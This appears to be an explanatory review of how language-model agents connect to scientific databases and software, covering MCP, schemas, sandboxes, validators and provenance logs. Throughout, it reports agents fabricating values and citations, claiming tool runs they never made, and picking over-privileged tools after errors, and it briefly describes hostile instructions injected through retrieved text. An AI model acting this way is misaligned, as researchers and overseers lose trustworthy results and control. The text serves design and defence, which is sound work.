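# Connecting language models to scientific databases and software: guardrails and the verification of results

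## What it means to connect a language model to scientific tools

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text that includes textbooks and research papers, so it can answer many questions about chemistry or genetics without looking anything up. Scientists keep their records in separate databases of protein sequences, crystal structures, clinical trials or telescope observations. They analyze these records with software that might align two DNA sequences, fit a curve to a spectrum or compute the energy of a molecule. Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting language models to these tools so that a model can query the databases, run the software and write up the results.

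Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool is any function outside the model, such as a database query or a spectral fit, that the model invokes by naming it and supplying arguments. Some researchers define "agent" more narrowly. In *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 115 studies and included only systems that planned several steps, kept some memory of their progress and changed course in response to results. They excluded systems that look something up once and then answer.

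### How the loop works

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an agent that pairs OpenAI's GPT-4 with 18 chemistry tools and works in a loop. The model first receives the user's request and a list of the tools, with a description of each and the input it expects. It writes a "Thought", a short passage on the state of the task and the next step, followed by "Action" with the name of a tool and "Action Input" with the arguments. Text generation then pauses while an ordinary program runs the named tool and adds the result to the text after the word "Observation". The model continues from the longer text with a new Thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

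The model writes a database request, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request or refuses it, so the model never accesses the database directly. Later systems often use structured calls, which the harness can check against a schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's permitted inputs and expected outputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives these systems an open standard for finding and calling tools.

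A longer task combines many such calls. Gao, Zhu and Zitnik (2025), in *From Models to Scientists*, connected an agent to ToolUniverse, a collection of more than 600 scientific tools, and asked for a safer and more effective alternative to lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. The agent searched the literature for the enzyme that the drug acts on and retrieved structural relatives of lovastatin from the ChEMBL chemical library. It then used one model to predict how tightly each compound binds and another to predict how the body would absorb and process it. It identified pravastatin, an existing drug with fewer off-target effects, and a second molecule that was already patented. A database record may hold a chemist's measurement, while the binding figure is a prediction, and a report can easily present the two as the same kind of evidence.

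### What a model gets wrong on its own

Asking the model often works for well-known facts. But databases hold many facts that few people write about, filed under keys that carry no meaning. UniProt, the main protein database, files the human tumour suppressor p53 under the accession P04637. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) calls such an accession an opaque key, since it encodes nothing about the protein's structure. A model can match an accession to its protein only if it learned the pairing in training.

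In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) put 1,600 genomics questions to ten model set-ups. One task was to convert opaque gene identifiers from the Ensembl database into ordinary gene symbols. On this task, GPT-4o without web access got 99% of the answers wrong, and models rarely responded that they could not answer. The models tested are now old, but this kind of error is hard to notice because a wrong gene symbol looks exactly like a right one.

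Invented citations are a countable form of the same problem, because outsiders can check whether a reference exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The share they could not match to any real title held fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. They treated the earlier level as ordinary bibliographic error and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the four collections they studied. This estimate extends the trend up to August over the rest of the year. It is probably low because it counts only non-existent titles. In a set of biology preprints, 85% of the invented references remained in the published journal version. Rates also vary widely by model, from 11.4% to 56.8% across the ten models tested in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

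A model's knowledge also stops at the end of its training data. Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, point out that models often present outdated findings confidently, without indicating that newer work exists. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, tested this limit by asking Coscientist, their GPT-4 agent for planning and running chemistry experiments, to use a heater–shaker module released after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent's first program contained a wrong command name for the device. The agent then searched the device's documentation and corrected the program, which ran.

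Repeated runs also differ. Coscientist changed its strategy between runs of the same task. In *El Agente Gráfico*, Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) found that a quantum-chemistry agent using GPT-5 nearly always solved an exercise at least once in three attempts but succeeded in all three only about half the time.

### What tools repair and what they leave open

Letting a model look things up fixes many of these errors. In the GeneTuring test, GPT-4o converted 99% of the gene names correctly with web access, compared with 1% without it. General models scored close to zero or gave no answer when asked to match a stretch of DNA to its place in the human genome, but GPT-4o got 92% right once Shang and colleagues connected it to the databases and search software of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Web access barely helped with questions about single-letter variants in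 DNA, probably because many of these variants are rare and hardly appear on ordinary web pages.

A tool also has to receive the right question. Bran and colleagues note that any tool becomes useless when the reasoning behind its use is flawed and the input is garbage. For example, if the model searches a database for the wrong compound, it can get back an accurate record that doesn't answer the user's question.

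Some tool calls appear to succeed but return incomplete or ambiguous data without alerting the agent or the user. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools within ToolUniverse for such failures. In one of their examples, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and the agent reports on them as if they were the full set. They confirmed 91 failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the database's own programming interface (its API) and 25 in the wrapper, the thin layer of code that presents the interface to the agent. The audit focused on places where documentation and bug reports suggested problems, so the 91 failures do not give a failure rate. Most of the faults occurred before the data reached the model, and even a much better model cannot read a field that the interface never sends.

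Physical experiments can also go wrong when the code is valid. Coscientist wrote valid code to analyze a caffeine sample in a remote-controlled laboratory, and the laboratory executed it without error, but the results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample.

### Guardrails, in prompts and in code

A guardrail is a rule or check outside the model's judgment that can block, correct or withhold an action or an output, such as a program that refuses a query with a malformed identifier. A prompt asking the model to double-check its identifiers is not a guardrail, because it relies on the same model that made the mistake to follow it.

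Pantha and colleagues use "guardrail" more broadly, to include retraining the model itself. Their paper is an early explanation of why science needs its own guardrails. General-purpose guardrails dealt largely with issues such as toxic content, privacy and fairness. Llama Guard, for instance, sorts a model's outputs into categories that the user defines. In research, answers also need to reflect current findings, credit their sources, be consistent when a question is repeated and deal sensibly with conflicting studies. The paper rates time sensitivity among the least developed areas and suggests checking answers against up-to-date sources. It offers a taxonomy and proposals, but leaves later studies to examine how well such checks work in practice.

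In *PEN-STACK*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) compared putting a rule in the prompt with putting it in code in genome writing, the insertion of whole genes into DNA. They gave three models forty design goals that required 240 quantities only a computation can supply. Without tools or any warning, the models made up nearly all of them. When the prompt warned against fabrication, two models made up none and the third, a small one, made up 5 of the 240.

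That is a good result for a prompt, but there are still two reasons to enforce the rule in code. Zero in 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%, and the prompt needs a fresh test with every new model. PEN-STACK builds the rule into the software, which records the tool that produced each value and returns an explicit "unknown" instead of a number when a request is outside a tool's scope. With these tools, none of the three models fabricated anything on the same forty goals, but the rule did not make the small model any better at the work. That model obtained only 27% of the required quantities through a tool, compared with 81% and 84% for the other two.

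### Three levels of validity

A properly documented number can still be wrong. To see how, it helps to distinguish three levels that people easily confuse: structural validity, procedural verifiability and scientific validity.

Structural validity means that the inputs and outputs have the right types and units, and values that can occur together. For example, the quantum-chemistry agent that Bai and colleagues built checks that a molecule's electric charge fits the arrangement of its electron spins, and sends the settings back to the model for correction if it doesn't. Procedural verifiability means that an outsider can see which steps and settings led to the result, and can run them again. Scientific validity means that the result is true of what it is meant to describe.

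Suppose someone asks an agent how tightly a new compound binds to an enzyme, and the database has no entry. The model writes a data file anyway, with a dissociation constant of 42 nanomolar (the concentration at which the compound occupies half of the enzyme molecules), a temperature of 298 kelvin and a note that the value is the mean of three replicates. A standard script then converts the constant into a binding free energy of about −10.1 kilocalories per mole, using the formula ΔG = RT ln K, where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and K the dissociation constant in moles per litre.

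Nobody measured the 42 nanomolar value, but the file passes every structural check because all the fields are present and the values are plausible. The calculation also passes the procedural checks, because the log links the free energy to a script and an input file, and anyone who reruns the script gets −10.1 again.

Requiring the log to also include the database record that the input file came from would catch this. It would not catch a genuine record for a closely related enzyme used in place of the right one, or a calculation that runs properly but gives the wrong result. For example, when Bai and colleagues gave GPT-5 only web search and code execution, its calculations put the atoms of chlorine trifluoride in a flat triangle, but the real molecule is T-shaped.

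### From the Robot Scientist to ChemCrow and Coscientist

Automated research is older than language models, and its early systems kept good records. The Robot Scientist programme, led by Ross King, commissioned a laboratory robot called Adam at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism, the KEGG database and standard sequence-search software to propose which genes might encode enzymes that biologists knew existed but had not traced to a gene. It then tested its proposals by growing yeast. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 such enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses at the usual 5% significance threshold. At that threshold, about one of the 12 could be due to chance. In *The Past and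 Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, though he is assessing his own system.

Adam recorded its hypotheses, experimental plans and results in a formal logical language, so a program could query all of them. The record had 9,312 linked units nested ten levels deep, from the whole investigation down to a single replicate with more than 300 readings. Such a record was practical partly because Adam did one kind of experiment, within a fixed vocabulary. An agent built on a language model accepts almost any request in ordinary English, and it keeps no comparable record unless someone builds the software to do so.

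ChemCrow and Coscientist, both from 2023, showed what the newer approach could do. ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran them on a robotic platform at IBM. Coscientist had four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, reading documentation and carrying out experiments. It designed and performed two well-known types of coupling reaction, though people still moved the plates by hand.

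Judging the output was harder. Bran and colleagues had expert chemists compare ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 alone, and had a second copy of GPT-4 grade the same answers in the role of a teacher. The chemists preferred ChemCrow; *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 grader gave higher marks to plain GPT-4, typically because its answers read more fluently and looked more complete, and it could not reliably tell clearly wrong chemistry from sound work. Bran and colleagues reason that a model that doesn't understand enough to answer a question can't properly grade the answer either. The trial was small, with 14 use cases and one model from 2023, but this concern has shaped later designs. Bai and colleagues still use a language model to judge whether a task is complete and well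 reported, but they use a fixed numerical check for energies and molecular geometries.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the change since Adam this way: "The capability transferred; the verification did not." Of the 24 working systems it examined, mostly from computing research, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider needs to repeat a run. Runs have also grown much longer. According to *Speak to a Protein*, Kosmos, an agent released in November 2025, works for hours on a single task, reading thousands of papers and executing tens of thousands of lines of analysis code.

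### Where a result can be checked

Nobody will reread all of that, so much of the checking has to happen along the way. Answering the earlier binding question involves most of the steps where checks are possible.

The model makes a plan and writes its first call. Before anything runs, the harness can compare the call with the tool's schema and reject it if it lacks a required unit or requests a forbidden action. If the database then returns a record, software can check that it concerns the right enzyme from the right species and that the list of matches is complete. In the calculation that follows, an established procedure with fixed settings needs little further inspection, but a tool that the agent has just written should first pass a set of automatic tests, called the tool gate.

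When the model drafts its report, a program called a report validator can trace each number to its source and reject any number without one. If the 42 nanomolar value has reached the draft, the validator should reject it. The proper outcome of an empty database search is a declared failure, which states explicitly that the agent could not complete the task. The last part of the harness, the release gate, controls which finished outputs people may use. After that, people do the checking. A scientist reads the analysis, another group repeats it, or someone measures in a laboratory how tightly the compound binds to the enzyme.

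## How calls to scientific software are specified, checked and restricted

An agent works on scientific data through individual tool calls, and the harness can inspect each one before any software runs. For example, *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that measures regular patterns on laser-processed surfaces. A researcher uploads a scanning electron microscope image and asks in ordinary English how far apart the ripples are.

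### One call from description to log

The harness first gives the model the tool's name, purpose and schema. The schema has three parameters. "file_id" is a string with the image's identifier, "mag_label" is a string with the magnification, and the optional "particle_analysis" is either true or false. The model also reads a short document with the instruction to take the magnification from the information bar on the image.

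The model then generates the arguments. If the bar shows x40000, it writes a call to the tool "sem_fft" with the image's identifier and the label "x40000". The call is still only text in a fixed format, which software checks against the schema. A call that uses the name "magnification" instead of "mag_label" fails, although a human reader would know what the model meant. This strictness is useful because a program that ignored unknown names might use a default magnification without warning.

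A valid call goes to an analysis program on the laboratory's own computer, which holds the calibration for that one microscope. The program finds the distance at which the pattern repeats and returns it with figures. The harness adds this output to the model's input, and the model writes its answer.

The last step is the log entry. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) list what a full record of a run should contain, including the prompts, the tool descriptions, every call with its arguments and results, the errors and retries, the software versions and anything a person did during the run. They want the record to include both the requested configuration and the one that ran, since a request may allow several versions of a program. In the microscope example, such a log would show that the model passed "x40000", but not whether the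 microscope took the image at that magnification.

### What MCP standardises and what it leaves open

Model providers represent tool definitions, arguments and results in different formats, so a laboratory that wrote its tools for OpenAI's models would have to adapt them for Anthropic's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, removes this extra work. The laboratory runs an MCP server, a program that offers its tools in a standard form. The harness contains an MCP client, which retrieves the list of tools from the server and sends the model's calls to it.

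The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) defines the format of these messages and separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but couldn't complete it, perhaps because a value was out of range. Clients should show tool execution errors to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again.

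The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. If a task needs continuity between calls, as a database transaction does, the server returns an identifier and the model includes it in later calls. This helps with record-keeping because the link between two calls now appears in their arguments. The protocol's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

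The MCP specification requires ("must") servers to validate all inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool and sanitize outputs. It only recommends ("should") that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, check results against the output schema, set time limits and keep a log. An application can therefore comply with MCP without an approval step or a log. MCP also doesn't guarantee that servers meet their requirements, because a server that skips these steps can still exchange correctly formatted messages.

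A server can attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive and whether it is safe to repeat. If there are no hints, a client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and is not safe to repeat. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

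The protocol also does not check scientific meaning. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool's output schema requires the temperature to be a number, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the written description. If the server returned a temperature in Fahrenheit, such as 72, the result would still pass the schema check.

### Four ways to connect a model to scientific software

Not every agent uses tools in this strict sense. Menzo and colleagues surveyed agent systems in particle physics in a September 2026 letter and sorted the 31 entries by what the model can write.

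| Interface | What the model writes | What people fix in advance | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form code | Any code or commands | Background guidance and instructions | 12 |
| Structured handoffs | Any code, with results in a set format between stages | The format of the intermediate files | 7 |
| Fixed backends | A command, a configuration file or a short program for established software | The scientific software | 4 |
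| Callable tools | The name of a function and its arguments | The scientific software and the list of operations | 8 |

The interface determines how much checking remains for each new task. When the model writes free-form code, someone has to verify every new program. Structured handoffs make the files between stages easier to check, but the code that produced them is still new. With a fixed backend or callable tools, scientists can validate the software once, before any agent uses it. They then need to check only whether the model chose the right operations, set them up properly and combined them sensibly.

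HepScript, one of the fixed-backend systems, is a small programming language for particle-physics analysis. Its restricted grammar limits the kinds of program the model can write, which leaves fewer ways to make mistakes. But the restriction also makes HepScript hard to use for analyses its designers didn't anticipate.

Menzo and colleagues therefore consider free-form code appropriate while a method is still changing, and recommend turning the stable parts into tools. Adamidis and colleagues, who also compared a fixed tool with freshly written code on light-emission spectra, likewise see little benefit in fixed tools for exploratory work. The letter's case for tools rests on reasoning, and it does not compare error rates across the four interfaces. Its lead author also helped build HEPTAPOD, which makes up two of the eight tool-based entries. Only five of the 31 entries offer their operations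 through MCP.

### Checking the form of a call

Six of the eight tool-based entries check a call after the model writes it. If the call breaks the schema, the software rejects it and returns an error message, and the model tries again. This works with any model, but each mistake uses up a turn.

The two HEPTAPOD entries prevent malformed calls with a method called constrained decoding. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and picks each one from a set of candidates with different probabilities. Before each pick, constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the schema. In the microscope call, once "file_id" is in place, the only parameter names left are "mag_label" and "particle_analysis", so the model can't write "magnification". The company or program that runs the model has to support the method.

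Both methods control only the form of the call. Suppose the image was taken at a magnification of 40,000, at which each pixel covers 2.5 nanometres of the surface, and the ripples repeat every 240 pixels. The spacing is the number of pixels multiplied by the size of each pixel:

240 × 2.5 nm = 600 nm

Now suppose the model misses a zero when it reads the information bar and passes "x4000". Pixel size is inversely proportional to magnification, so the program takes each pixel to cover 25 nanometres:

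240 × 25 nm = 6,000 nm, or 6 micrometres

The reported spacing is ten times too large. An extra zero would have made it ten times too small, at 60 nanometres. The schema accepts all three calls, because "x4000", "x40000" and "x400000" are all strings. Rerunning the faulty call wouldn't reveal the error either.

### Checking the values and their meaning

A value-level check tests the content of a call. In particle physics, it might require that a mass isn't negative or that the particles leaving a collision have the same total charge as those entering it. GRACE, a system for designing particle-physics experiments, checks values against physical constraints.

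Such a check works well for impossible values, but 4,000 is an ordinary magnification for an electron microscope. To catch the missing zero, the tool needs a second source of information. If the image file stores the magnification, the tool could read it and stop when the model's value differs. The tool could also compare the answer with what physicists expect. Laser-made ripples often have a spacing close to the laser's wavelength or smaller, so a spacing of 6 micrometres from an 800-nanometre laser is suspicious. Some surface structures are that coarse, though, so a warning makes more sense than a rejection.

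Other errors appear only when one tool passes its output to another. A particle-physics simulation may give each simulated collision a weight, and two programs can follow different conventions for what the weights add up to. Both conventions produce a list of decimal numbers, so the second program can read the list without raising an error and calculate the wrong rate.

To deal with this, Menzo and colleagues propose scientific contracts, which are machine-readable statements of what a tool assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, including units, reference frames, approximations and the range of conditions in which the method is valid. If a schema required a number, for example, a contract could add that the number is a mass in gigaelectronvolts, measured in the laboratory frame. A program called a compatibility resolver would compare contracts when someone assembles a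 set of tools and whenever one tool passes data to the next, and would classify each connection as compatible, convertible, incompatible or unresolved. The unresolved category would let a missing statement about units show up as an open question for the researcher.

Such contracts remain a proposal. Agent systems in particle physics have no shared vocabulary for them, and earlier efforts to record similar information showed how hard that information is to maintain across different analysis systems. Contracts also wouldn't catch the misread magnification, since "x4000" has the right meaning but the wrong value.

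### Physical limits on an instrument

Value checks matter more when a call moves equipment. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes an MCP server with 30 tools for controlling electron microscopes. Its schemas include physical limits. The specimen stage can tilt between −80° and +80°, an exposure can last from 1 millisecond to 60 seconds, and any region the agent selects must lie inside the image.

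In a test of the limits, an agent was told to tilt the microscope stage to 95°. The model wrote a properly formed call with that value, and the server rejected it before it reached the part of the software that controls the microscope. The error message gave the parameter's name and its limit of 80°. The agent reported the rejection and suggested an angle within the range. Because the server does the checking, rewording the request would not have changed the outcome.

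All the tests used a simulator. The 120 tests that didn't involve a language model passed in every run. In another 15 tests, a small model ran whole tasks, and 12 to 15 of these passed, depending on the run. The failures occurred because the model put the steps in the wrong order. A schema that checks one call at a time can't detect this, because each call may be valid by itself.

The rejection tests would probably give similar results on a real microscope, because the simulator and any real instrument share the same validation code. The tests show much less about how the whole system would perform in a laboratory, because the simulator's images are plausible but not calibrated, and dos Reis and Dravid leave tests on live instruments for a separate report.

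They also avoid describing the limits as a safety system. A tilt of 70° passes the schema, but a bulky specimen holder might hit something before reaching that angle. Their design therefore adds three layers above the schema: hardware interlocks that physically stop dangerous movements, operator approval, and the facility's rules on who may do what.

### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

Some of the most effective restrictions apply before the model writes anything. The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that analyses brain scans needs to read the original images but not to change them. *CyberNeuro* (Ren, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench for brain imaging that keeps original data in a folder the agent's tools can read but not alter. When an edit is necessary, the workbench makes a copy. It also checks every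 file path and refuses any that leads outside the user's workspace.

If an agent needs to run code it has written, the harness can run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. *ADEPT* (George, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching framework from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that divides tools among three servers. One queries databases such as UniProt, another runs heavy computations, and the third only executes code. The code server's sandbox has no network connection and strict limits on computing resources, so a faulty program can't send data elsewhere or monopolize the machine.

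A sandbox can't undo a physical action or recover the money spent on an expensive computation. An electron beam can permanently damage a specimen, so a person should approve such steps beforehand. The approval is more useful if the person sees the arguments, such as the exposure time, and not just the name of the tool. According to the MCP project's post on tool hints, developers of autonomous agents often dislike these interruptions and rely on sandboxes instead.

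Calls also need restrictions because retrieved web pages and documents can contain hostile instructions, which models can't reliably tell apart from the user's. The main defence is to limit what the agent can do after it reads outside text. For example, the harness can mark a session as exposed to outside text, then block any action that could send private data out or require approval for it.

### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

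Permissions limit what an agent can do, but within those limits it may still use a more powerful tool than a task needs. To correct one entry in a database, for example, it might choose a tool that edits a single record or one that can rewrite the whole database. Either would work, but a mistake with the more powerful tool could do far more damage.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often agents use more powerful tools than a task requires. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as business, databases and healthcare. Each offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first attempt with an ordinary tool produced a temporary error, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

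Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at first in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. None of the scenarios involved laboratory work, but the pattern is relevant to research agents because scientific databases and computing clusters also have temporary faults.

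One possible remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models, with a label on each tool giving its type of access and a score from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels of the same length that gave response times had no such effect, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

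On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once, even though a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful option helped more, in the best case raising the share of tasks that a model completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That model still failed to complete almost half the tasks this way, so it is safer not to give an agent the administrator tool if it never needs administrator access.

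### Fixed rules and model-based classifiers

The limits on tilt and file access are fixed rules, so the same input always gets the same result. Other guardrails rely on the judgment of a second language model. In the example in NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, the developer writes a policy in ordinary English, such as a ban on abusive language. The policy and a message are then sent to the model, which answers yes or no to whether the message should be blocked. The software can check the user's input, the agent's final answer or both this way.

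The input check doesn't cover what tools return. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a tool that looks up a client's identifier returns the words "BOMB ME" instead. The phrase typically appears in the agent's answer when only the input check is on, but the agent declines to respond when the output check is on as well. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking outputs whenever an agent uses tools.

Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier of this kind can recognise an insult that no programmer thought to list. But it can also classify similar messages differently, and a check on the final answer comes too late to stop a tool from moving a microscope stage. A check for offensive content is also unlikely to detect a spacing of 6 micrometres that should be 600 nanometres. Fixed rules are better for limits that can be written as a number or a list. Classifiers are more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether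 a message contains private medical details in an unexpected form.

### CyberNeuro's separation of planning and checking

CyberNeuro combines many of these restrictions in one system and limits the language model's authority over them. It divides each task among four components.

The planner, which uses a language model, turns the user's request into a set of steps, each with its inputs, settings and expected outputs. The validator, which is ordinary software, checks the plan against each tool's schema, then checks permissions, file paths and whether the required programs are available. The dispatcher runs only the steps that pass. The validator then examines the files they produce, and the reporter assembles the results that the validator has accepted. If a program fails, automatic repair components can suggest a fix, but the revised step must go through the validator again.

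When an input or a required program is missing, CyberNeuro marks the task as blocked. This matters because a system that skips checks it can't perform gives the least protection when something is already wrong. Even if a program reports success with an exit code of zero, the validator fails the task unless the expected file exists, is readable and meets rules specific to brain imaging. Each run produces a receipt listing the commands, software versions, file fingerprints and check results.

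Ren and colleagues also trained a small model to do the planning. Training raised its score on 62 test cases from 40.3% to 69.4%. In the four cases where the model should have asked for help or refused, it used a tool every time before training and never after, though four cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. The compressed version that users install scored 62.9% overall.

In a broader test of 28 processing pipelines, 12 passed, 14 failed with the chosen input or software, and two were blocked because a required program was missing. The workbench was far from covering every task, and the results don't show how many errors the validator caught. For the two blocked pipelines, the system worked as intended by reporting a missing program instead of a result.

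### When a model writes the tool's output itself

CyberNeuro's separation also helps when a model writes text that looks exactly like a tool's output without calling the tool. Schemas can't address this problem because there is no call to check. In a loop like ChemCrow's, the model may write the observation itself if the harness doesn't stop it after an action. Structured calls make this less likely, since the harness delivers each result in a separate message, matched to its call. The model can still state in its final report that it ran a fit when it didn't.

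The risk is probably greatest after an error. Adamidis and colleagues note that when a tool fails, models try to be helpful by looking for another way to finish, which can lead to a plausible but incorrect result. Their instruction document therefore specifies what the model should do in particular kinds of failure. The PEN-STACK trial doesn't show how often an agent skips an available tool, because the models that made up values in that trial had no tool to call.

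The practical defence is to ignore the model's account of what it ran and instead check the harness's log for a matching call and look for the file that the call should have produced. CyberNeuro also rejects output from a program's demonstration mode, which can look like real results but is unrelated to the user's data.

Even when an agent did call a tool, the result may not support the agent's conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish between an output that influenced a decision and one that justifies it. For example, an agent could measure the ripples in one image and then make a claim about a different sample. The log would correctly show that the tool ran before the agent made the claim, but the measurement would not be evidence for that claim.

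## How databases are queried and used to check a model's statements

Agents query databases either to find an answer or to test a statement a model has already made. In both cases the agent has to translate ordinary English into a request the database can process, and many errors start there. A query can have the right form and permissions and still retrieve a fact about the wrong gene.

### From a question to a record

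Suppose a user asks which chromosome carries the human gene for p53, a tumour suppressor protein. The agent first has to choose a database. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) offers dozens of databases through one programming interface, including separate ones for genes, proteins and genetic diseases. The Gene database is the right choice because it records each gene's location.

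The agent then has to find the name that the database uses. Researchers say "p53", but the official symbol of the human gene is TP53. With the symbol and the species, the agent can write a call to esearch, NCBI's search function, using two arguments:

`db=gene`
`term=TP53[sym] AND human[orgn]`

The response contains the identifier 7157. A second call passes this number to esummary, which returns a summary of the record, or to efetch, which returns the full record. The agent confirms that the record is for human TP53, reads the location and answers that the gene is on chromosome 17. It should cite the record as NCBI Gene 7157, with the date of the search, so readers can open the same entry.

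Other databases accept queries in a formal language. SQL works on tables, so if a laboratory kept its own table of genes, the same question would be:

`SELECT chromosome FROM genes WHERE symbol = 'TP53' AND species = 'Homo sapiens'`

SPARQL queries three-part statements, such as "protein P04637, encoded by, gene TP53". According to Expasy, the web portal of the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, one SPARQL query can combine several databases, but the person writing it needs to know how each one organises its data. Many biologists don't, so it is attractive to let a model write the query.

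### GeneGPT and NagGPT

In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) taught Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, to make calls like those in the p53 example. Their prompt contained a description of NCBI's interface and four solved examples. The loop was like ChemCrow's, except that the model requested a call by writing a web address followed by an arrow. GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1 on nine tasks from the GeneTuring benchmark, compared with 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, and 0.12 for ChatGPT alone. The solved examples mattered more than the description. With only the description, the model failed every task, but one example was enough for everything except matching DNA sequences.

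Jin and colleagues also read all the errors. The model sometimes called the wrong database, or gave a name where the interface expects an identifier. Sometimes it overlooked an answer that NCBI had returned. On simple questions about gene names and locations, like the one about p53, most failures happened when the call was correct but the response didn't contain the answer.

GeneGPT's design proved fragile when its models were replaced. By 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn both models it used, so Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, rebuilt it with GPT-4o-mini. In one version, the score for locating DNA sequences in the human genome fell from 0.42 to 0.07, largely because the new model didn't write its calls in the format the software required. A version with a more standard agent loop mostly improved on the original. Its remaining errors came mainly from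 gaps in NCBI's data and from long responses that made the model lose track of the question.

GenomAgent, a system built by Abedini and colleagues, queries several databases at once and writes small programs to extract the relevant part of a long response. Its average score was 0.93, though Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of their changes raised the score.

*Steering veridical large language model analyses* (Cinquin, 2024) describes NagGPT, a system that places a program between ChatGPT and about a dozen databases, including UniProt and Ensembl. The program intercepts each query and gives incorrect ones special handling. It saves large responses to files, then shows the model a short excerpt with comments to guide the next step. ChatGPT also confused the identifiers of different databases, invented data, and reported actions it had not taken. Cinquin found only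 partial remedies for these problems.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A malformed call usually produces an error message. Other mistakes return a normal-looking answer, and they need different checks.

Names often cause errors. NCBI lists "p38" as another name for at least three unrelated human genes, MAPK14, AIMP2 and CRK, so an agent that takes the first match may describe the wrong one. A study of queries to Open Targets, a database that links drug targets to diseases, found that the largest remaining source of error was recognising names, such as resolving "ALS" to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (Makarov, Stroganov and colleagues, 2026, *Natural language querying of biological databases with large language models*). The agent should retrieve every candidate, use the rest of the question to choose among them, and ask the user if more than one still fits.

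Some search tools don't allow this choice. Singh and colleagues found that the search in ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, couldn't distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form, so the agent received irrelevant results along with relevant ones.

When a model recalls an identifier from memory, it may give one that belongs to a closely related object. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write research case records without any tools and then looked up the identifiers. They found errors in 13 of 30 drug records but in none of the 10 protein records. Only three of the 13 errors were a database number or article identifier that didn't exist. Most of the others involved a different form of the same drug, for example one with atoms arranged differently in space. Checking only that each identifier exists would therefore probably have missed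 most of the errors. PRAXIS instead searched the ChEMBL database by drug name and automatically replaced all 13 faulty entries. Twelve of the replacements passed a spot check, and one was sent to a person for review.

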